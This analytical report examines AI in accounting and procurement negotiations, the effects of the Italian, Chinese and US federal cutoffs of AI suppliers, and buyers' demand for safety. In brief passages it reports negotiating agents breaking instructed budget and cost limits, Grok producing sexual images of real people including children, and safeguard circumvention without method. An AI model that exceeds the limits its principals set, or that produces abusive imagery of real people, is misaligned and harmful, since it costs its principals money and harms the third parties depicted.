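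*Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie's public registration of the study, notes that the firms had chosen for themselves whether to use AI, and sets out an experiment that would randomly assign accountants to work with or without it. In a pilot of that experiment, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence that the software helps, but it covers one of the simplest jobs in bookkeeping.

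The effect on errors in real accounts is less certain. Accountants using AI sorted transactions into 12% more ledger categories, so a client might see bonuses and benefits separately instead of one figure for payroll. The added detail makes accounts more useful if the entries are right, but it doesn't mean they are right. In the survey, 62% of accountants worried about errors from AI.

The software attached a confidence score to each suggestion. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway. Experienced accountants also used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which are estimates of costs a firm has run up but not yet recorded. As a result, they gained more from AI than beginners did.

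In customer support, beginners gained most and the best workers gained little or nothing. The pattern differs in accounting, probably because a support worker soon learns from the customer whether a suggestion was wrong, while a bookkeeper may not learn of a mistake until an auditor finds it. A beginner in accounting therefore needs to be able to recognize a wrong entry already, which comes from years of making entries by hand. Firms that give this work to software will have to train their future reviewers in some other way.

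### Closing the books without an accountant

Models do much worse when nobody corrects them. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set at month-end in ten invented companies. The tasks included reconciling accounts, posting bills and calculating accruals, and for each one the model had to find and read about seven files. Nine models each attempted every task eight times.

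The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks, every model failed every attempt. The results came out in July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. Benchek and colleagues built the test from tasks on which three leading models had scored badly, so models should do better on ordinary bookkeeping. Mercor, which made the test with Ramp, recommends accounting-specific training as the remedy, and it sells expert-written training material to AI developers.

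The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. Models usually found the right files but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Muse Spark 1.1, checking a law firm's accounts, corrected a labelling problem worth $2,950, confirmed that several balances agreed, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had missed $23,500 in lawyers' fees that the firm should have recorded as an asset. A hurried reviewer would probably have approved this answer, because the items it did report were correct.

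These tasks also use enough tokens for the fee to matter. With a limit of $50 per attempt, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average and Muse Spark cost $5.25, yet their scores were within four points of each other. If an accountant costs $40 an hour, $32.36 buys about 48 minutes of their time. A firm would still have to pay someone to check the result, so an agent at that price saves money only on jobs that take an accountant well over an hour.

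### Walmart's 89 suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and can't negotiate with all of them. About a fifth of its agreements used standard terms, because hiring more buyers to improve them would have cost more than it saved. In early 2021 its international division tried a chatbot from Pactum, an Estonian start-up, on 89 Canadian suppliers of goods its stores use, such as shopping carts. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes what the chatbot could trade. Walmart wanted better payment schedules and was willing to soften its right to end a contract at any time. It could also offer suppliers a chance of more business in return for lower prices.

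The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers, in an average of 11 days, and saved Walmart 1.5%. If the 1.5% covers only the deals that closed, the saving across all 89 was closer to 1%. Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and by late 2022 it was closing deals with 68% of suppliers and saving 3%.

Other accounts give larger savings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* puts Walmart's average at 7% to 10%, and Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, told Fortune in 2021 that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% per deal. The figures come from different dates and countries, and people can differ in how they count an earlier discount or a longer payment period as a saving. None comes from a comparison with similar suppliers that the chatbot didn't approach. The 1.5% is the safest figure because it refers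 to a known group of suppliers.

The chatbot used some language processing to interpret replies, but it was not a language model in today's sense. A customer's "rule-based framework", as Raconteur calls it, determined what it could agree to. Kahn (2021) reports in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* that Pactum's negotiation experts first asked the customer for its targets on price, delivery and payment, the trade-offs it would accept and the limits it would not cross. The software then asked the supplier questions to find out what it valued, and looked for the combination of terms that was best for the customer and still acceptable to the supplier. Pactum dates its first automated negotiation to June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when it saved a limousine business €80 in a deal with a Spanish taxi driver.

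Pactum was slow to let language models negotiate, even after the models had improved. When Lyons interviewed Rand in 2024 or later for *Using AI to Reach Agreement*, the company was using language models behind the scenes to sift data. But Rand said that having one negotiate was "impossible today" because a supplier could talk it into revealing the customer's secrets. Pactum has since changed its approach, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes its current products as language-model agents. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the customer still sets rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside them goes to the customer's staff.

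Walmart's trial shows that a large firm wanted automated purchasing before language models could do it, and that rule-based software met much of that need. Walmart also used online auctions, in which up to 150 suppliers bid against each other over about two hours, for 65% of its 2022 spending on things it doesn't resell. The shipping company Maersk, which had run more than 10,000 such auctions by June 2023, saved 7% to 8% compared with negotiating by hand. These older tools may partly explain why few American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI for sourcing.

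Language models can make the smallest contracts worth negotiating. In 2021, one of Pactum's price plans charged $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. At a saving of 3%, a contract had to be worth $20,000 a year to cover even the $600 fee. Negotiating a $5,000 order would have saved only $150, which a cheap language model could make worthwhile.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Pactum, also funds research on the risks of AI and was one of Anthropic's first backers. Pactum nevertheless built and sold its first product without using a large language model from Anthropic or anyone else.

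### When both sides send a model

If purchasing departments use agents, suppliers will use them too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers instructed buyers to stay within a budget and sellers never to sell below cost.

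Some buyer agents broke the rules by agreeing to prices above their budgets, and some seller agents did so by accepting less than they had paid. A few buyers offered more than the retail price they had been given. Buyers with generous budgets also settled too easily, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could, so a purchasing manager who tells an agent the true maximum may end up paying more.

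The weaker model usually did worse, especially as a seller. Most of the other models earned almost ten times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest model. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Those models are now old. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer that knew how strong demand was bargained with a seller that didn't. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but some accepted contracts that lost money for one side. This happened in 19.2% of cases with models in the cheapest tier, 0.6% with the middle tier and none with the best models.

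A firm could prevent most of these losses with a few lines of ordinary code that calculate the profit on each proposed contract and reject any that would lose money. Liang and Xu left out such checks to see how the models would behave without them. Fixed limits like those in Pactum's first product are just as useful for constraining a language model, and they matter most to firms that buy the cheapest model.

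Paying for a better model doesn't guarantee a better deal. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's best model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models, so it might suit a purchasing department better than a sales department. The instructions mattered more than the model's developer or tier. How patient the prompts told the agents to be accounted for 90% of the differences in the split that the experiment was designed to produce.

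In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. In parallel versions of the market, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. Those with the stronger one closed about two more deals and sold identical items for $3.64 more on average, ForkLog reports, and the people who lost out often didn't notice. A company with thousands of small suppliers would be even less likely to notice a worse deal, since it hardly knows what a good price for each contract would be.

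Some agents lose deals through basic procedural mistakes of a kind that rule-based software doesn't make. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a November 2026 tournament in which one model took so long over its first decision that it ran out of attempts and forfeited the deal, and it did the same on three successive days. Another deal failed because a model kept entering the price in a field that had to stay blank when it accepted an offer.

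### What large firms had to change

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan has one of the better-documented deployments of 2026. Its sales invoices are complicated because the price of each load depends on the by-products in the material. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that agents processed about $500 million of these invoices in six months, for a single product line. The company chose processes that had many cases, took a lot of manual work and depended on data that agents could handle, and it set separate targets for each. It says the savings are significant but gives no figure, and it plans to extend the system to other products.

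A 0.1% error on $500 million would cost $500,000. Customers will complain if the agents charge too much, but few will report a bill that is too low, so Freeport-McMoRan has to look for undercharges on its own.

Other firms started less carefully. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, then decided that the number "wasn't telling me the true story" and began looking at whole processes instead. Salesforce cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few with a specific purpose. Both companies had treated adoption as the goal, as one would expect of firms afraid of falling behind.

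Redesigning the work also means writing down rules that staff carry in their heads. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an agent processing a $45,000 consulting invoice. The written procedure required extra checks only above $50,000, but the firm had since changed its policy, and the purchasing department now had to review anything over $25,000. The agent followed the old procedure. The supplier's record flagged the invoice for review, and the order showed that purchasing hadn't approved it, but the procedure didn't tell the agent to check either. An experienced clerk would probably have known about the new limit from a conversation or an email. A firm that replaces the clerk with an agent has to keep its written procedures up to date, which it may never have done properly.

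Companies also have to decide which agreements need human approval. According to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought items without human approval, while at Maersk an expert approves the final deal. Walmart's choice makes sense because a bad price on these items lasts only until the next order.

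### Auditors and outsourcing contracts

Language models are less likely to embarrass a firm publicly in the back office than in customer support, because nobody outside the firm sees a bad ledger entry. A rude or absurd reply to a customer can be in the newspapers the next day. Training on human feedback is therefore less important here, since a model that matches invoices needs accuracy more than tact. A developer with no interest in how its models treat people could still sell to an accounts department. But mistakes can also build up because outsiders are less likely to point them out. For example, a supplier that is paid twice may say nothing, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer may complain within minutes.

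Audit rules also make it harder to remove the reviewer. American law requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor examines those controls too. One basic control is that different people must record and approve a payment. *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an AI accounting system, keeps the two roles separate and logs every action with a name and time. It also leaves the arithmetic to conventional software, so that the model can't invent a figure. A firm may have to keep its finance reviewers even after mistakes become so rare that checking for them no longer saves money, the point at which it could drop reviewers in customer support.

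A firm can cut its spending more easily when the work is already outsourced. Saving each clerk an hour a day doesn't shrink the payroll, but a firm that pays an outsourcing company by the invoice can buy less of the service or let the contract lapse without dismissing any of its own staff. Some organisations in the MIT interviews saved millions this way. These savings are better evidence of a gain than an executive's estimate of time saved, because the firm is paying its supplier less. However, some of the lost jobs are at the outsourcing companies, so they don't appear in surveys of firms about their own employees.

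Outsourcing companies are adopting agents. Millward (2026), in *How Solution Providers Are Putting AI Agents To Work*, reports that PwC, which runs some operations for its clients, is moving from traditional outsourcing to services that rely on agents. PwC reports rapid growth but has an interest in saying so. Morgan Stanley, also cited by Millward, expects agents to compete for firms' labour budgets, which tend to be larger than their technology budgets. An outsourcing company that charges a fixed price per invoice has a particularly strong reason to automate, because it keeps the whole saving until the client renegotiates. The client may not know or care whose model does the work.

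## What happens when a safety-motivated supplier is cut off

If firms hardly care whose model does the work, a firm that loses its supplier should switch to another instead of going back to working by hand. Customers have faced that choice in three places. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response to an order from the country's privacy regulator. OpenAI shut out customers in China in 2024, and Anthropic did the same in 2025. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

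A firm would prefer no model only if the substitute were very bad. The hypothetical support department gained $115,000 a year from a model that was right 80% of the time, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $4,000 a year to it. With a substitute that was right only 70% of the time, it would still gain $75,000. Provided that staff still caught the mistakes, it would do better with no model only if the best substitute were right less than about 51% of the time. If reconnecting the order system and testing the new model cost $60,000, the department would earn that back within a year. Firms would therefore probably use the substitute despite complaints, and stop using models only where rules or timing left them without one.

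### The order of 27 February 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any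 business with it.

Several agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, helps thousands of staff summarise, draft and translate. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the department switched it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved its knowledge cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024. Staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a source who knew the system said the order showed the department was right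 to build StateChat on several companies' models.

Losing thirteen months of knowledge matters more to diplomats than to most office workers. GPT-4.1 would have no information about a government that took office in early 2025 unless someone gave it the documents. But this loss is a poor measure of how far OpenAI was behind Anthropic, because GPT-4.1 dated from April 2025 and OpenAI had since released stronger models. *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (Free Malaysia Today) quotes a memo saying that StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now". The department seems to have chosen the approved model that was most readily available.

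About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been writing code with Anthropic's products. A spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved easily to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were trying out xAI's Grok. The department had just announced the change on the president's instructions, so it was unlikely to complain, but its account is plausible because moving 100 engineers to tools already on sale is not a big job.

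When the Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude on 2 March, ChatGPT and Gemini were still available. The department had given all its staff ChatGPT two months before it added Claude, and FedScoop reported at the time that its deputy secretary encouraged people to ask both and compare the answers. The department had also taken Anthropic's $1 offer, so leaving cost it almost nothing in fees.

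NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* cites an anonymous employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The employee said that Claude had no substitute for reviewing scientific studies and that losing it would wipe out 18 months of effort. The agency had spent a year teaching reviewers to write prompts. Much of that skill should carry over to Gemini, so "wipe out" is probably too strong, and this is only one person's account. Still, someone who reads complex study reports all day is well placed to notice a weaker model.

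Some agencies simply stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management had only been testing it, and a spokeswoman said the loss shouldn't affect the agency's work. NASA was piloting one Claude chatbot and planning another, and FedScoop could not tell whether either had a replacement ready. Managers have little to lose by dropping projects at such an early stage.

### Why the Pentagon found it harder

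A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another is simple. In ordinary business software, a programmer changes the web address the program sends requests to, the password and the name of the model. The slower work is rewriting prompts that relied on how the old model behaved, rerunning the test cases, and checking that the new model still calls the order database correctly and stops where it should. At the Pentagon, security officials must also approve the replacement before it is used on a classified system.

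That approval can take longer than the six months the president allowed. In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times (2026), the head of a company that supplies the government said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A unit that obeyed the deadline could therefore spend six months to a year without a model. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the order, but a contract does not replace certification.

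When the dispute broke out, Claude was the only model allowed to run in classified settings, and its rivals were still negotiating for access. One Pentagon official told Fortune (2026) that the leadership was alarmed to realise it might depend on one software provider "without another alternative". Two weeks before the order, another official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses.

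Air Force Times found staff reluctant to comply. Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, the clearest case in any of these episodes of users doing without a language model after losing one. Others delayed, including a chief information officer at a federal agency who was betting on a settlement before the deadline. Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. An IT contractor complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. The people quoted were mostly anonymous and had chosen to talk to reporters about a decision they disliked, so they may be unhappier than the average user.

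Switching also makes it harder to catch mistakes, at least for a while. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about this early period. Staff had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and the next model would go wrong in different places. Slower checking could be expensive. In the support department's figures, a $42,000 gain turned into a loss of about $425,000 when clerks needed two minutes instead of one to find a mistake. The cost would not appear on any invoice, but a clerk checking an unfamiliar model could easily be that much slower for the first few weeks.

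Contractors also had to choose whether to keep using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that one of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that if the measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give the court a high figure, but its argument depended on those customers being able to manage without Claude.

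### The courts, and the models the government still wanted

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and the GSA put Anthropic's products back on its platform. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude, as could defence contractors in work that wasn't for the Pentagon.

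Both courts have since ruled more fully, and they remain split. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Legal writer Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November while the request was pending, that the court will probably grant it. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and civilian agencies are free to buy it.

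While the government defended the ban, it was also trying to get Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) notes that she treated this as a sign that officials didn't fear sabotage. It is also evidence about how easily the government could replace Anthropic's models. It could replace Claude in an office chatbot within days, but it made exceptions for a model that could find software flaws better than what it had.

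Customers lost Anthropic's newest models in June for another reason. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic then took both models down for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 30 June, and Mythos 5 only for government-approved American organisations. The models had been out for just a few days, so hardly any firm can have built a process around them, and the order did not cover older versions of Claude. A purchasing manager might still see the episode as a reason to keep a second supplier, as the State Department had.

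### China without OpenAI or Anthropic

OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but many programmers there used them through its programming interface, often by routing their traffic through another country. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block this traffic from 9 July. Chinese suppliers made them offers within days. Alibaba's cloud division promised help with switching and 22 million free tokens, enough for about 6,700 support replies of the kind that cost 0.9 cents each. It also advertised one of its Qwen models at a fiftieth of GPT-4's price. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, offered 150 million tokens and training.

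Routine business use in China continued. Alibaba had been running an assistant for Taobao's support staff on its own models since January, and a leading Chinese e-commerce platform also added generative AI to its merchants' software in 2024. But this was an imperfect test of a cutoff. Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, so a large company that needed GPT-4 could probably still buy it.

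Anthropic's restriction of September 2025 went further, barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever that company operates. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would be 4% to 6% of it. Zhipu again offered free tokens, along with a programming plan at a seventh of Claude's price. Its interface accepted requests in Anthropic's format, so a customer could switch by changing little more than the web address.

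Anthropic's estimate suggests that the substitutes weren't equal. Chinese-owned companies were paying Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars even though Qwen, DeepSeek and Zhipu's models were on sale for far less, and firms don't usually pay several times the price for the same thing. Much of that money was probably for programming, where Claude was strongest, rather than for answering customers or matching invoices. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, removed Claude from its programming tool Trae in November 2025, it gave paying users extra usage to make up for the loss.

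Some Chinese developers apparently found ways to keep using Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accusation helps Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on selling chips to China. But if it is accurate, some of the models that replaced Claude in Chinese offices got part of their ability from training on Claude's answers.

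### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after making changes the regulator had asked for. Economists have studied the episode because it suddenly cut off users who had done nothing to cause it.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block on ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. Many Italians therefore seem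 to have kept using ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country.

A fall of one half is hard to believe. Even if half of Italy's programmers had been using the four-month-old ChatGPT every day, output would have halved only if all of those users had stopped work completely. Kreitmeir and Raschky later repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 GitHub users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones did less routine work. The larger study is more reliable, and its evidence suggests that losing ChatGPT in April 2023 did not consistently harm programmers' output.

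Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italian share prices during the ban and found that firms more exposed to generative AI had returns around 9% lower than those of less exposed firms, with the worst effects among small and young companies. Lost work can't explain a gap that big. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all of its profit for four weeks would justify a fall of only about 0.6%. Investors may have expected the ban to last, or to spread across Europe. The exposed firms may also have differed from the others in some other way that affected their returns that month.

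Italy's block of ChatGPT is weak evidence about routine office work. Few firms had deployed language models by April 2023, so the block mostly affected individuals with free accounts. People in Italy could also still use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.

### What a firm could switch to today

An American or European firm that lost Claude tomorrow could switch to models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta or Mistral, or to one of many open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and have tended to trail the best closed models by some months. OpenAI also released open-weight models in August 2025.

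A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can't lose it the way Chinese programmers lost GPT-4, because the developer can't take it back. The firm can keep running that version for as long as it has the chips. Anthropic similarly argued in court that it could neither change nor switch off the copies of Claude inside the Pentagon's systems. However, a developer can stop publishing newer versions of an open-weight model.

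Few businesses had taken up this insurance by the end of 2025. In December, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what firms spent on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It put open-weight models at 11% of business use, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese ones at about 1%. Menlo has a large investment in Anthropic, which may bias its estimates in Anthropic's favor, but the decline in open-weight use is striking because those models were improving quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens in late 2025, and Chinese ones averaged about 13% over the year. OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers and hobbyists, many of whom use open-weight models for role-play, so its figures are better evidence of what people can use than of what companies have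 chosen.

Open-weight models appear able to do this work despite their low use. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters matched GPT-4.1 on reconciling invoices, and the first large gains in customer support came from an assistant built on GPT-3, which today's open-weight models far surpass. Most firms don't need an open-weight model as a backup while three big suppliers compete for their business. Some organizations couldn't use Chinese models anyway. Several American agencies and states have barred DeepSeek from official devices, and a bank's lawyers may object to a Chinese model even when it runs on the bank's own computers and sends no data abroad.

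Losing all three big suppliers at once would be far more disruptive than losing one. By Menlo's figures, they took 88% of business spending on models, so the remaining suppliers would have to serve several times as many customers. They could eventually do so, because the data centres that now run Claude, GPT and Gemini would have spare capacity to rent out. Firms would probably keep the simplest uses going, such as drafting replies and reading invoices, and suspend agents whose error rates they could no longer be sure of.

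### The replacements were not independent

Every company the Treasury's engineers turned to has some connection with people who worried early about AI risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, both have some claim to be safety-motivated. Musk, who started xAI, also co-founded OpenAI and has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. The order therefore showed what happens when an agency replaces one of these companies with another, which gives little reason to conclude that they made no difference as a group.

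China comes closer to a market without safety-motivated suppliers, because its firms could get good models from companies not usually described as safety-motivated. But those companies started late and relied on research published by Google and OpenAI and on investors persuaded by ChatGPT's success. When a Chinese firm replaced GPT-4 with Qwen in July 2024, it used a substitute that might have arrived years later if OpenAI had never existed.

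The cut-offs also don't show how a supplier affects its competitors. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept selling to other customers, so OpenAI and Google had as much reason as before to improve their models and cut their prices. If Anthropic had disappeared altogether, the substitutes might have become a little worse or more expensive each year, and nobody at the State Department could have noticed the difference.

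Users had changed as well. By 2026 the State Department had a chatbot that thousands of people knew how to use, a security process for approving models and a budget to pay for them, so it needed only a new model to run the chatbot. In 2020 it had no such chatbot, and a department that couldn't get GPT-3 would not have looked for a replacement, because it wouldn't have known that it wanted one.

A fair test of whether demand alone would drive the use of language models would have to remove OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together, before anyone knew chatbots would sell. The closest case is the two years after GPT-3 came out, when Google and Meta could have built and sold a rival but their leaders chose to spend the money on other things.

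## Whether buyers pay for safety

A firm choosing a replacement model compares how well the candidates do its work. If a model sends out wrong refunds, leaks one customer's details to another or insults people, the firm loses money or damages its reputation, usually within days, so it will pay a developer to prevent this. Many other harms cost the buyer nothing. A customer may drop a valid claim because a support agent misinformed them, or a fraudster may use the same model to write invoices that look like a real supplier's. Some harms also come too late to affect the purchase. An agent can pass every test in its first month and make serious mistakes two years later, after the staff who would have noticed them have left.

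Suppose a fault in a model costs the firms that use it $10 million a year and costs other people $90 million, and a developer could fix it for $20 million a year. The fix would save a net $80 million a year. But the firms would pay at most $10 million for it, so a developer that responds only to customer demand would not make it.

In one consumer case, in the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexual images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The users got what they asked for, and the harm fell on other people. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, xAI added technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers.

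### What managers say they look for

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) is the best recent evidence of what American firms want from a supplier. The polling company surveyed 3,003 people at manager level or above between 21 and 24 July 2026. Of these, 2,003 worked at businesses of any size, 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees and 500 at companies with 5,000 or more.

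At the largest companies, 78% called the accuracy and quality of answers very important in deciding whether to keep or change a platform. Security, privacy and data handling came second at 75%, and legal, risk and compliance requirements got 73%. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors at 52%. At companies one size down, cost ranked last at 45%. This fits the calculation for the support department, where two extra points of accuracy were worth more than a 13-fold cut in the model's price.

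With a 4-point margin of error, the order of the top three doesn't mean much, but the gap between them and cost is real. A bigger weakness is that a manager can call all twelve factors very important without giving anything up. Answers about past decisions are a little more informative. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI tools in the past year, 49% gave better model quality as a major reason, 48% gave security or privacy, and 22% gave lower cost. But nobody had to choose between a safer model and a cheaper one, so the survey doesn't measure how much extra a firm would pay for safety.

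It also covers only some kinds of safety. "Security" here mainly means that the firm's own data stays private. The written results name five of the twelve factors (the fifth is ease of use), and none of the five is harm to people outside the firm. Compliance comes closest, because a firm that must obey a law protecting outsiders will look for a model that helps it do so, but that demand originates with legislators.

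A reputation for safety hasn't made Claude the usual choice either. At the largest companies, 20% of respondents said their firm had approved or was using it, compared with 73% for Microsoft Copilot, though the comparison is unfair to Anthropic because most of these companies already bought their office software from Microsoft. The 45% who expected to move more of their work to open-source or self-hosted models are more telling. A firm that runs an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less, so the developer's safeguards stay in place only as long as the firm wants them.

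### Air Canada's chatbot

The law can give a firm a reason to prevent mistakes that would otherwise cost only its customers. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the same reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for a round trip and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, though it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon.

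Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me*. To win *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

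Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that a chatbot is part of the airline's website, that the airline is responsible for all of the website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

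Air Canada's chatbot may well not have been a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out and the airline never explained what kind of program the chatbot was. The reasoning applies either way, and would also apply to a printed leaflet.

Until the ruling, the mistake had made money for Air Canada. Moffatt had paid $650.88 more than the bereavement fare, and said they wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price. Suppose that one misinformed passenger in twenty goes to a tribunal. The airline pays that passenger $812 and keeps about $12,400 from the other nineteen. For wrong answers of this kind to stop paying, the award would have to be around $13,000, twenty times what the passenger lost. One in twenty may even be generous, since Moffatt spent fifteen months on the claim. (The story reached the *Washington Post*, and the bad publicity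 probably cost Air Canada more than the award did.)

The decision is also weaker than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that the ruling didn't come from a court. Air Canada lost partly because it relied on contract terms it failed to supply. A company that put a clear disclaimer beside its chatbot and brought the contract to the hearing might do better.

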